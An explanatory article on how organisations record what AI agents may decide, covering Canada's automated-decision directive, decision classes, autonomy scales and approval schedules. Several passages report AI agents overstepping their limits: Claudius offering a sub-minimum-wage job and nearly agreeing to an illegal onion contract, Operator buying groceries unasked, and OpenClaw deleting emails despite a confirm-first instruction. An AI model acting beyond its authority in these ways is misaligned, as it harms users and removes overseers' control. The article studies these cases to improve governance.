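# Documenting which decisions AI systems may make and who authorises them

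## Delegating decisions to AI systems, and the records organisations keep

Until recently, only people made decisions on an organisation's behalf. Companies and public bodies now also let AI systems send messages, change records and move money. Some keep a written record of what each system may decide, within what limits and on whose approval. The practice is new, and its terminology is not yet settled.

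In 2025 Anthropic had one of its Claude AI models, nicknamed Claudius, run a snack shop in its San Francisco office. Claudius handed out discounts indiscriminately and gave away too many items. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second round, in which staff put another AI agent, Seymour Cash, above Claudius as "CEO". Seymour Cash told Claudius that all financial decisions needed CEO approval. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the shop gave up the entire revenue on both. Seymour Cash denied more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for leniency towards customers and approved roughly eight times as many.

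Cash approved those refunds at Claudius's request. But Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so its approval was a weak check. Employees had installed Cash, but Anthropic's account does not name any of them as the person who decided how much the shop could refund. This hardly matters for an office fridge, and the experiment was partly intended to find such faults. A retailer with thousands of customers would want to know who had authorised refunds before it issued any.

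### How organisations delegate to people

Organisations have long set limits on the decisions of human staff through delegation of authority, in which someone who holds a power lets a subordinate use it within stated limits, usually listed in a schedule. Under the policy of Great Plains College (2024), in Canada, the president may commit up to $500,000 and charge up to $25,000 a month to a credit card, and the schedule also sets limits for lower ranks. At Royal Roads University (2023), each budget holder has a dollar limit for a single transaction, and a larger purchase needs the approval of a more senior employee whose own limit covers it. The Government of the Northwest Territories advises its departments to express spending limits as numbers, such as a dollar value per contract, which a clerk can check without having to ask what the author meant.

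A single purchase can involve several powers. In the Government of Canada's *Notes to the Agency’s delegation of spending and financial authorities chart* (2019), one federal agency treats starting an expenditure, committing the funds and contracting as separate authorities, so it can give them to different people. The Public Prosecution Service of Canada's *Delegation of Authorities* attaches powers to positions rather than individuals, so a power stays with the position when its holder leaves. The chain of delegation can also be traced from the Minister of Justice, who delegates to the Director of Public Prosecutions, who delegates in turn. Under the Service's *Supporting Notes*, the people designated in this chain are accountable for the powers they hold.

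Auditors regard all this as basic. US federal managers base their internal controls on *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), issued by the Government Accountability Office, the audit body of the US Congress. One of the first principles in the *Standards* covers the delegation of authority, along with organisational structure and the assignment of responsibility.

In a company, the same chain runs from the board to front-line staff. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how the board sets the strategy and delegates functions to management. Management writes detailed rules and delegates the work of applying them to front-line staff, who are given discretion in cases that the rules don't cover or leave unclear. A risk and compliance team checks that staff follow the rules and use their discretion reasonably, and internal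 auditors report to the board on management.

### What changes with an AI agent

Organisations mostly left software out of these schedules and controlled it through access rights, such as permission to read the customer file or write to the ledger. Access rights were enough because a person had already made the decision. A payroll program, for example, pays whatever a fixed formula yields, so the manager who approved the formula has in effect approved every payment in advance.

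Machine learning loosened that arrangement before AI agents came into use. In Caetano and colleagues' example of a loan-approval system, developers supply an objective and the records of past borrowers, and the system derives rules from them for predicting who is likely to repay. Managers used to instructing staff now have to work through developers, who may not know the lending business, to state a goal precisely enough for a machine. Managers and auditors may be unable to understand the resulting rules.

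An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps and carrying them out with tools such as a browser, a database or a mail account. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) distinguishes agents from automation by whether someone has fixed the steps beforehand. A fully scripted workflow is automation, however complicated it is. Agents suit work where people can describe the goal and the constraints but not the steps.

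In 2022, Caetano and colleagues warned that automating the front line removes all discretion from dealings with customers. An agent built on a language model, however, has plenty of discretion, because it can take in a complaint, weigh the circumstances and choose a remedy. But it lacks the things that made discretion tolerable in an employee. The World Economic Forum compares bringing in an agent to taking on a new member of staff, with the caveat that agents have no clear legal status, no moral responsibility and no reputation to protect.

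Spending limits alone do not solve this problem. An engineer asked Claudius about setting a price now for onions to be delivered in January, and both Claudius and Cash were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts. The baseline sum was $260, which almost any schedule of dollar limits would have allowed.

An AI system can also move from advising to acting without anyone deciding that it should. *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (Holmström, 2026) describes a billing support agent that at first looks up the customer's account and drafts a reply, which an employee checks and sends. Then someone adds one-click sending, gives the agent write access to the case file, or lets it handle a narrow class of "routine" tickets by itself. Each change looks like a convenience, but the company ends up with a system that makes statements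 to customers in its name. Holmström calls this "the quiet conversion of machine output into organizational action". He leaves aside uses that involve no such delegation, such as a manager asking a chatbot to summarise a document.

### Authority, autonomy and permission

Much of the confusion about agents comes from conflating three ideas. *Authority* is what the organisation permits the system to decide or do on its behalf. *Autonomy* is how far the system chooses its own steps and acts without a person directing it at the time. *Permission* is the technical access an action requires, such as the right to read or write to a database.

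An AI agent can have autonomy and permission without authority, as a grocery order shows. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, a user asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that carries out tasks on websites, to compare prices, and the agent reportedly went on to make a $31.43 purchase. The user wanted the autonomy, since such an agent is meant to spare people from clicking through the shops themselves. The agent evidently had permission too, because the order went through, but it had no authority to buy. OpenAI had said that Operator would ask for the user's confirmation before any purchase. This safeguard reportedly failed to stop the order, and the company acknowledged the failure.

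A gap between authority and permission can also be deliberate. Claudius could research suppliers and compare their prices, but Anthropic withheld access to a payment interface so that the agent always had to check with a person before a purchase. A limit is weaker when only the wording of an instruction enforces it. The accountancy body ICAEW recounts that Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, then watched it rapidly delete emails from a real inbox. Yue's explanation was that the inbox was much bigger than the dummy one used for testing, and that the agent had lost the original instruction along the way.

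Some sources do not separate authority from technical access. The World Economic Forum defines authority as the permissions granted to an agent, together with the authority to represent the organisation and, where explicitly granted, to make binding commitments. Holmström treats technical access separately, and the shop shows why this is useful. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, well under California's minimum wage. It had no authority to employ anyone, but making the offer required only the ability to send messages, which a shopkeeper needs. The organisation has to decide whether an agent that may answer customers may also offer them jobs, because no software setting separates the two. Other organisations can decide differently. Fortune (2026) reported that Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, went on to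 run a café whose lead agent posted job listings, screened applicants, interviewed them by telephone and extended offers.

### Who has to answer

Accountability is a particular person's duty to explain and justify how something went, to someone with the right to ask, and to take the consequences. Responsibility for a task is only the duty to carry it out. Legal liability is the duty the law imposes to compensate for a loss or bear a penalty, and it often falls on the organisation as a whole.

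At a refund desk staffed by people, the clerk is responsible for processing claims. The head of customer service is accountable to the finance director for what refunds cost, and perhaps to the board for whether customers were treated fairly. If the desk wrongly turns a customer away, the company is liable. If an AI agent replaces the clerk, the agent takes over the task, but accountability and liability stay where they were, because a program cannot owe anyone an explanation or pay damages. Caetano and colleagues caution that they do not mean "delegation" in the legal sense, in which a delegate receives the original decision-maker's legal authority, since algorithms are not legal subjects.

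In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. It replied that travellers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue, even after the journey, but another page of the site ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt sought the difference in fare at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The adjudicator, Christopher Rivers, called the airline's argument "a remarkable submission". He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal hears small claims, so the ruling carries little weight as precedent, but it rests on the simple reasoning that a company is responsible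 for its website, including the chatbot.

Air Canada was the *deployer* of the chatbot, meaning the organisation that puts an AI system to use rather than the one that built it. The airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, and the ruling did not depend on who had made it. Rivers also did not need to ask who at Air Canada had approved the chatbot to answer questions about fares, or who checked its answers against the airline's policy. The ruling settled liability but left the airline to arrange its own internal accountability.

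A deployer's internal limits may not protect it from outsiders' claims either. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies the legal distinction between actual and apparent authority to chatbots. A bot's actual authority consists of the scripts and protocols it has received. Apparent authority arises when a company's own conduct leads a reasonable customer to rely on its agent, and giving a bot the company's branding and an official customer-service role invites that reliance. If this theory holds, a company could be bound by a promise that its own rules forbade the bot to make. The Air Canada case does not test the theory, because Rivers decided it on negligent misrepresentation.

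When a shopper sends an AI agent to buy something, the bank may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Speakers discussed this at a banking conference in November, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). An article on payments in Fortune (2026) proposes that the agent's provider digitally sign a record linking the user's account, the agent and the task, so that a retailer can verify who issued the record and whether anyone has altered it. The article also calls for limits specific to the task and a check before each action.

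### The authorisation record

An authorisation record serves the corresponding purpose inside an organisation. This management document states what an AI system may decide or do in one use, within what limits, and on whose approval. Its name varies. The World Economic Forum proposes an "Agent Capability and Authorization Profile", and Holmström proposes a "delegation contract", which is an internal document, not a legal contract. AI developers also publish model cards and system cards, but those describe how a model was built and how it behaves in tests, not what a particular organisation allows it to do.

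The simplest entry in such a record resembles a line in the college's schedule. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that when Claudius later ran a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, it had a starting balance of $1,000 and authority to place individual orders of up to $80. The reporters still found ways to get items from it for free. A limit on purchases doesn't restrict what an agent may give away, so a useful record has to begin with the kinds of decision it covers.

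A written authorisation for refunds in Anthropic's shop might have allowed Claudius, the AI agent running it, to repay customers for goods that never arrived, but not to give refunds out of kindness. It would have recorded the cost of a mistake, which is one lost sale in an office shop but in a large retailer perhaps the same small error repeated many times before anyone notices. It would also have set limits on the agent's independence, for example by letting it approve refunds up to a certain sum and requiring a person's agreement above that. The named approver would have been an employee, not Seymour Cash, which was also an AI agent.

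The approval would also have needed an end date. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the first phase of the experiment, and on Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5 in the second, with new tools added along the way. Without an end date, the approval would have carried over to each new version without anyone deciding that it should.

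## How decisions are sorted into classes by their consequences

A decision class is a group of decisions similar enough in subject, effect and risk for one rule to govern them all. The subject is what the decision concerns, such as a customer's complaint that a parcel never arrived. The effect is what changes as a result, such as money being moved or an account being disabled. The risk is how likely a mistake is and how much it would matter. "Refunds" is usually too broad a class, because £20 for a lost parcel and £4,000 for a disputed holiday call for different checks. "Refunds of up to £50 for parcels that the carrier lists as undelivered" is narrow enough. A proposed class is too broad if a manager can find a case in it that should get a closer look or go to somebody else.

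Approving and refusing the same application can belong to different classes. According to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, the department's software picks out routine applications for streamlined processing, but trained officers make every refusal. By contrast, Employment and Social Development Canada's *Privacy impact reports 2026 to 2027* describe a planned system for student-loan repayment assistance that will approve or refuse borrowers within seconds. Staff will see only the applications that need further verification, such as checks of income or medical documents. Both approaches are defensible, because judging an immigration application can take a lot of discretion, whereas a borrower's eligibility may depend on a few facts that a computer can look up.

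### Why the unit is the decision

A single AI model in a single application can make very different decisions, so one rule for each model or application would fit some of them badly, though it would be less work because the IT department probably has a list of both already. Claudius, the agent in Anthropic's office shop, priced snacks, issued refunds, offered someone a job and nearly agreed to an illegal contract for onions. If one rule had covered all of these, either a manager would have had to approve every discount on a can of cola, or the agent could have hired people without approval.

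The same decision can come from different applications or from a person. A bank might close an account through a fraud-detection tool, a chat assistant or a clerk, and the customer loses access to the money in each case. If the rule on closures is tied to the chat assistant, the bank loses the rule when it replaces the assistant.

Whether Canada's federal rules on automated decisions apply to a system depends on how it is used, so similar technology can be covered in one case and not in another. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules cover a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action, but not one that directs people to government websites. They also cover an AI summary of a client's details for an officer who will determine the client's eligibility for a programme, but not an AI summary of a news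 article.

Listing decisions takes someone who knows both the business and the software. For an agent that chooses its own steps, the list will never be complete. Nobody at Anthropic, for example, would have thought to list onion contracts. The list therefore needs a default, and the safe one is to leave any decision outside the listed classes to a person.

### What counts as a decision

Two court cases show how hard it can be to tell whether a computer's output is a decision. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in December 2023, a lender had refused a loan to a German applicant. SCHUFA, a private credit agency, had given the lender a score that used personal data to predict how likely the applicant was to repay. When the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain, the agency described its method in general terms and withheld the details as a trade secret.

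EU data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that the lender made the decision and it did not. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges also worried that counting only the lender's refusal would leave a gap in protection, because borrowers would have to ask the lender for an explanation that only the agency could give, and the agency would not owe them one.

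Under this test, the same score could be a decision at one bank and advice at another, depending on how far each bank's staff rely on it. To tell which it is, an organisation has to find out how often employees depart from the software's recommendations, because inspecting the software isn't enough.

The Full Federal Court of Australia reached the opposite result in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). A tax officer had entered details into a computer template, and the system produced a letter that the officer did not check before it went out. The letter said that the taxpayer, Pintarich, could clear a debt, including interest, by paying a lump sum of about A$839,000 by the end of January 2015. Pintarich paid. The tax office then asked for the remaining interest, on the ground that nobody had decided to waive it. Two of the three judges agreed. In their view, a decision requires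 somebody to reach a conclusion by a mental process and express it outwardly, and nobody had reached a conclusion in this case. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that automated systems are undermining the expectation that a human mental process comes before every decision.

The cases suggest two criteria for what counts as a decision, the effect on the person and the state of mind of an official, though they do not strictly conflict, since the courts were applying different laws to different questions. The effect is a much better criterion for an authorisation record. If the record used the Australian majority's criterion, the official's state of mind, it would be nearly empty, because no official reaches a conclusion about each case in most of what an AI agent does. The record should also cover statements on which people will reasonably act, such as Pintarich's letter or the Air Canada chatbot's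 advice on bereavement fares, whether or not a court would call them decisions.

### What a mistake can do

The consequence of a decision is what it can do to people, money, rights or safety. The obvious place to start is the size of that consequence in a single case. In the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), departments rate the possible effects on rights and freedoms; equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy; health and well-being; economic interests; and the environment, each on a four-step scale from little or no impact to very high. Separate ratings are useful because a wrongly denied benefit might be worth only a few hundred dollars and still leave someone without medicine.

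The number of people affected matters too. Canadian departments state what proportion of clients the system will apply to, in bands from 0–25% up to 100%. They also state whether being left out could harm anyone, and how bad it would be to include or overlook someone wrongly. A proportion is an odd measure of reach, though, because a system that handles all of a department's 40 clients falls in the top band, while one that handles 400,000 of two million clients falls in the bottom one. A company would do better to record the number of decisions a month.

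Duration and reversibility are easy to confuse. Duration is how long the effects last if nobody intervenes, and the Canadian options range from brief through months and years to perpetual. Reversibility is whether anyone can put things right, with options from reversible to irreversible. A wrong entry on a credit file may last for years even though a clerk could correct it in a minute. A message to the wrong person takes a second to send, but nobody can make the recipient forget it. Reversing an action may also leave some of the harm in place. For example, a marketplace can reopen a seller's account in January, but the seller has still lost the Christmas trade.

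The Canadian questions on impact do not cover how soon someone would notice an error, which often depends on who gains from it. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund will probably complain within days, but one who gets a refund by mistake has a reason to keep quiet, so such errors can continue until an accountant finds them. Late discovery can also make a reversible decision irreversible. A shop can reinstate a cancelled order the same afternoon, but perhaps not a week later, when the stock has gone to someone else.

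### Canada's directive

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is probably the fullest public scheme of this kind. It took effect in 2019, covers about 97 institutions, and applies to systems that federal departments developed or bought after April 2020. It governs administrative decisions, which are those that may affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as granting a permit, hiring a public servant or opening an investigation into a person's conduct.

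The Government of Canada's rules cover systems that assist officials as well as systems that replace them. A system that gives an officer a score, a recommendation or a summary is in scope even if the officer makes the final decision. The technology need not be AI. The rules cover a simple rules-based program if it replaces human judgement, but not one that only applies a clear legal minimum age of 18. Research and test systems are exempt unless they are pilots whose output affects real clients. The rules do not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, because of its founding statute, or to the Canadian Armed Forces, which do not meet the legal definition of a department. For national security systems, compliance is only encouraged, as far as possible.

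Departments assess a project's risk with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire last updated in May 2026. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points, including up to 52 for the 20 questions on impact and up to 55 for the 16 on data. The other risk questions cover the project, system, algorithm and type of decision. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, such as consultation, audit trails and privacy safeguards. If a project earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the department deducts 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the project in one of four levels. Departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, and then publish it.

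The directive sets stricter requirements at each higher level. The Government of Canada amended it on 24 June 2025, and according to its *Progress on AI in government*, the changes included stronger senior-level accountability. The table combines the current score bands with the requirements in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft the government published for that amendment.

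| Level | Score | Likely effects of a decision | Who makes the final decision | Expert review | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief, easily reversible | The system may | None | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term, likely reversible | The system may | At least one expert | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | 51–75% | High, difficult to reverse, potentially ongoing | A person must | At least one expert | Deputy head |
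| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible, perpetual | A person must | At least two experts | Treasury Board |

An assistant deputy minister is a senior official in charge of a programme, and the deputy head is the top civil servant in the department. The Treasury Board is a committee of ministers. Under the draft, people check the system's quality at Levels I and II and can override it, but they need not see each case. At Levels III and IV, they review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness before deciding.

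The approval for Level II may have changed between the draft and the final text. Button, a consultancy that helps departments with these assessments, reports in *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector* that deputy ministers must personally authorise systems at both Level II and Level III. Its account otherwise matches the draft, with human intervention mandatory from Level III and Treasury Board approval required at Level IV. Either way, the rule is stricter than in the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which required no approval for Levels I and II.

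The scheme gives a whole project one score, which is a weakness for anyone who wants to copy it. The student-loan system both approves and refuses loans, and these decisions may deserve different levels. Adding up points can also hide a severe consequence. A project with the maximum on every question about the decision and its impact, and zero on everything else, would score 60 points out of 169, or 36%, and be placed in Level II. A real project with such grave effects would probably also score points for personal data or public scrutiny. Still, an organisation designing its own classes can avoid the problem by basing a minimum class on the most severe dimension, so that an irreversible decision never falls into the lowest class. ISO/IEC's *AI system impact assessment* (2025), an international standard, similarly has a clause on thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses alongside its impact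 scales.

### Whether departments comply

There is little public evidence on compliance. The first goal in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) was to "increase and verify" departments' compliance, which suggests that the Secretariat was not satisfied with it. The review proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve a summary of how each system meets the directive and send it to the Secretariat before the system goes live. The Secretariat would then publish an annual overview. Its current guidance refers to a reporting requirement with the same number as the proposed one, so the Secretariat appears to have kept this part of the plan.

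Button, a consultancy, reports that systems predating the June 2025 amendments had until 24 June 2026 to comply. It also notes that departments score themselves and that nobody independent enforces the directive. Mabkhout writes in *Directive* that instruments of this type guide officials' discretion but are not truly legally binding. The 2023 text left sanctions for breaches to the Treasury Board.

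The federal government has published an early version of a register of its AI systems, compiled from the published assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to questions in Parliament. Outsiders can compare the register with the published assessments. If a listed system has no published assessment, that does not prove the department skipped one, because the system may lie outside the directive.

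### Refunds and account closures

A company has an obvious shortcut available, which is to multiply how often a decision goes wrong by what each error costs and to sort by the result. Suppose an online marketplace uses an AI system for two jobs. In Class A it decides 20,000 refund claims a month and gets 1% wrong, and each mistake loses either the company or a customer £30. In Class B it closes 40 sellers' accounts a month for suspected fraud, again with 1% wrong, and each wrongful closure loses the seller £15,000 in sales. The average monthly losses are equal:

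- Refunds: 20,000 × 1% × £30 = £6,000
- Closures: 40 × 1% × £15,000 = £6,000

Refund mistakes and closure mistakes each cost £6,000 a month on average, which would put them in the same class, but the refund losses are steady while the closure losses are occasional and large. Refunds produce about 200 mistakes a month. If the mistakes are independent, the monthly loss will be between roughly £5,200 and £6,800 in 19 months out of 20, so the company can budget for it. Closures produce an average of 0.4 mistakes a month. About 67% of months have no mistakes, 27% have one, which costs £15,000, and 6% have two or more. Each closure loss falls on a single seller, who may go out of business before the company reopens the account.

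The 1% error rate is also much less reliable for closures. The company can get a fair estimate of the error rate for refunds by checking a decent sample from one month, but a month's 40 closures are too few for that. If the true error rate for closures were 3%, losses would average £18,000 a month, yet about 30% of months would have no mistakes. A manager could see a clean month or two and conclude that the system was fine.

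The cost of review differs even more:

| | Refunds | Closures |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a month | 20,000 | 40 |
| Time to review one | 2 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Time to review all | 667 hours | 20 hours |
| Loss prevented per hour, if reviewers catch every mistake | £9 | £300 |

Reviewing every refund would take about four full-time employees, and each hour of their work would save at most £9, which is less than the UK minimum wage. Reviewing every closure takes less than three working days a month. Even if reviewers caught only half the mistakes, each hour spent on closures would save £150.

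Refunds and closures therefore need different rules. The system can decide small refunds alone while staff check a random sample. Checking a sample of 500 takes about 17 hours. It should contain around five mistakes, so 25 would clearly indicate a problem. A person should decide each closure before the account shuts. If fraud happens too fast for that, the company can let the system take a milder step, such as holding a seller's payouts for a day while an employee reviews the case. A short hold is far easier to undo than a closure, so it belongs in a different class and can have a looser rule. Deciding how much independence a system should have within each class requires a separate scale.

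### Gaming the score

People who want a project approved have an incentive to score it low, and Canada's questionnaire gives them some opportunity to do so. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, departments that do not know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score, which makes a project look safer on risk questions. A few questions have an "unsure" or "unknown" option, but departments that choose it must give an explanation.

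The deduction for mitigation also creates a sharp threshold. A project with 95 risk points scores 56%, which is Level III, so a person must make the final decision. If the department can claim 62 of the 77 mitigation points, the deduction lowers the score to 48%, which is Level II, and the system may decide alone. With 61 mitigation points there is no deduction, so a single generous answer about consultation could let the system decide every case without an official.

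Defenders of the scheme can reply that the deduction rewards real safeguards and that departments are accountable for their answers, since they must publish the assessment and supply documentary evidence on request. Under the 2024 draft, the responsible assistant deputy minister must also approve the assessment, and outside experts must review it as well as the system. These requirements are real deterrents, but expert review starts only at Level II, so someone gaming the questionnaire would aim for a Level I score to avoid it.

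A company can make the classes harder to game by sorting decisions on facts that leave little room for interpretation, such as the largest sum the system can pay out or whether staff can undo the action. It also helps if someone outside the project team assigns the class. Some uses may be better ruled out without scoring, so that no number of mitigation points could make them acceptable. The Canadian review proposed naming certain uses as unacceptable, such as police action against someone based only on an AI-predicted probability of crime.

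Purchasing staff have long split orders to stay under their spending limits. An AI agent with a £50 refund limit could divide a decision in the same way, paying a £120 refund in three parts, perhaps because a customer suggested it. The usual remedy, which also works for agents, is to apply the limit to the total for one customer over a period rather than to each payment.

### When small decisions add up

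Sorting decisions by their individual consequences also risks allowing a large harm made up of many small ones. The calculation above assumed independent mistakes, but an AI system's mistakes often have a common cause. If a faulty update raised the refund error rate from 1% to 10%, no single £30 refund would look alarming, but the extra loss would be about £1,800 a day. That would be minor if someone noticed the next morning, but after three months the total would be more than £160,000, exceeding the loss from ten wrongful closures.

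The company should judge a class of decisions by its total consequences as well as by those of a single case. It can cap what the system pays out in a day and base the frequency of checks on how fast losses would mount. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat similarly suggests reviewing an assessment more often when service volumes are high or the system affects many clients. Refunds need not move into the same class as closures, because a person reading refund claims one at a time would have difficulty spotting a pattern across thousands of them.

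A cap on each class still does not limit harm that adds up across classes. In one week, a seller might lose a refund dispute, drop in the search rankings and have a payout held, each under a different rule. Each decision might be minor and easy to reverse, but together they could put the seller out of business. In its 2024 review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed that departments consider the cumulative impacts of AI on individuals, groups and communities, but it did not propose a way to measure them. A company could start by counting the adverse decisions each customer has received from all its systems and referring anyone with several to a human reviewer.

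## Authority levels for the system and for the people who approve it

Authorising an AI system involves two scales. One measures how far the system may act, from giving advice to acting without supervision. The other measures how senior a person must be to allow it. A more independent system does not always need a more senior approver. An agent that reorders printer paper all year unsupervised needs an office manager's approval at most, while one that drafts letters admitting liability for injuries may need the general counsel's, even if a person reads every letter before it goes out.

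### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have graded machines by their independence for almost fifty years. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978 for the remote control of undersea machines. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer lists the options, at level 3 it narrows them down, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time. From level 7 it acts first and reports less and less, until at level 10 it ignores people altogether.

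Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the operator doesn't respond. The computer takes no action at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Any company that sends approval requests to a busy manager's inbox also has to choose whether an unanswered request stops the action or lets it proceed.

Parasuraman and colleagues later applied the idea separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A fraud system might gather and analyse evidence by itself but leave a person to close the account.

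*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It names its five levels after the role left to the user. To show that the level is a design choice, the paper keeps the model and tools fixed and uses the example of a user asking the agent to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 the user does the research while the agent suggests search queries. At level 2 the user and agent edit a plan together and divide the work. At level 3 the agent leads and asks the user which literature to explore further. At level 4 the agent consults the user only for things like a password or approval of the report's format, and at level 5 it delivers the report without consulting them.

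Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) draws on this scale for the four degrees of human involvement in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The two line up roughly as follows:

| Level in Feng and colleagues | What the user does | Nearest degree in Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans and directs the work, calling on the agent for help | Agent proposes, human operates |
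| 2. Collaborator | Shares the work and can take over at any time | Agent and human collaborate |
| 3. Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, but may be unable to take over | No separate degree |
| 4. Approver | Resolves problems the agent cannot, and approves specified actions | Agent operates, human approves |
| 5. Observer | Reads the activity logs and can switch the agent off | Agent operates, human observes |

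The boundary between two of Singapore's degrees can depend on a single number. In IMDA's examples, when agent and human collaborate, the agent needs approval at significant steps such as making a payment, whereas when the agent operates and the human approves, it needs approval for a payment above a predefined amount. A company that raises the threshold from zero to £50 therefore moves some way up the scale, perhaps without anyone regarding it as a change in the agent's autonomy.

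Level numbers are also hard to compare across scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, includes one by Morris and colleagues in which level 2 is "AI as a consultant", meaning that the AI takes on a substantive role only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the user is the consultant at level 3, and the agent is in charge of the work. "Collaborator" is level 3 in Morris and colleagues' scheme but level 2 in Feng and colleagues'. A manager who approves "a level 3 agent" could reasonably mean level 3 in either scheme, so an authorisation record should describe what the agent and the person each do, and use the number only as a label, if at all.

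### What a single number hides

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency depends partly on an agent's tools. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator runs continuously in the background, processing large volumes of sums without supervision, so it has high autonomy and low agency. Another agent has more agency because it has many tools, but less autonomy because it keeps asking its user for feedback.

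IMDA shows a similar contrast for software engineering agents. One agent may search and read any file to diagnose a fault without asking, but cannot change anything. Another can browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step or by following a fixed procedure. A scale of autonomy alone would rank the read-only agent higher.

The chart's other axis is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions to use them. IMDA also calls this range "authority", so the chart does not separate what an agent is able to do from what the company allows it to do.

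IMDA treats autonomy as a combination of how much an agent's instructions leave to its own judgement and how closely people are involved. A payroll program makes no choices, yet it may pay £2 million in salaries every month without supervision. It would rank near the top of a scale based on the user's role but at the bottom of one based on freedom to choose, and neither ranking would show how much money it pays out.

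*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines autonomy independently of permission to act, but its five levels still mix the two. An agent at level A2 needs approval before any action with consequences, while one at A3 acts alone within set limits. An agent at A4 may also delegate part of its authority to subordinate agents. The step from A3 to A4 therefore adds a permission without making the agent more independent in its own work. A company might want to withhold the power to delegate from an agent that it otherwise lets act without approval.

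A level on Feng and colleagues' scale also does not guarantee that a person is involved, because they define the user as whoever issues the initial request, "human or AI". Seymour Cash, the AI "CEO" of Anthropic's shop, could count as an approver under this definition, so an organisation that wants a human approver has to specify that the approver must be human.

### How often a person should check

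Between full supervision and none, someone has to decide how many steps an agent may take before the next checkpoint. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, offer a simple model. Suppose each step is correct with probability at least *p*, provided that every step before it was correct. A stretch of *L* steps is then entirely correct with probability at least *p* to the power *L*. If the organisation wants that probability to be at least *τ* (tau), the longest stretch it can allow is

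*L\** = ln *τ* / ln *p*, rounded down to a whole number.

If each step is 95% reliable and the target is 50%, a stretch can be at most 13 steps long. That target is very lenient, since it allows an almost even chance of an error in each stretch. A 90% target would allow only 2 steps, or 10 if the agent's reliability per step rose to 99%.

The quality of the checks matters more than the number of steps. In Li and colleagues' example, an agent takes 100 steps with a check at least every 13, and each check corrects 99% of the faulty work that reaches it. The chance that any of the eight checks leaves an error in place is then at most 3.8%. If each check corrected only 80%, that upper limit would rise to 56%. Checking every two steps instead would not help, because with 50 checks at the same 80% rate the limit would be 63%.

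A single check at the end does better than either on this measure. With 99% correction the bound is about 1%, because there is only one chance to miss something. But this assumes a reviewer can still repair everything at the end, which is untrue if the agent has already paid a supplier or deleted a database. Reversibility is therefore a better guide to where checkpoints belong. Li and colleagues and IMDA both call for a check before an irreversible action. A separate problem is that reviewers may not exercise real judgement at these checkpoints.

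### Who may approve what

An approval schedule for an AI agent has to cover two different acts. One is approving a single case that exceeds the agent's limit, such as a £300 refund. The other is granting the limit itself, which approves every future case below it. The online marketplace described earlier, with its refunds and account closures, might divide them like this:

| Decision | What the agent may do | Who decides a case beyond that | Who may grant or widen the agent's authority |
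|---|---|---|---|
| Refund for an undelivered parcel | Pay up to £50 | Team leader up to £500, then head of customer service | Finance director |
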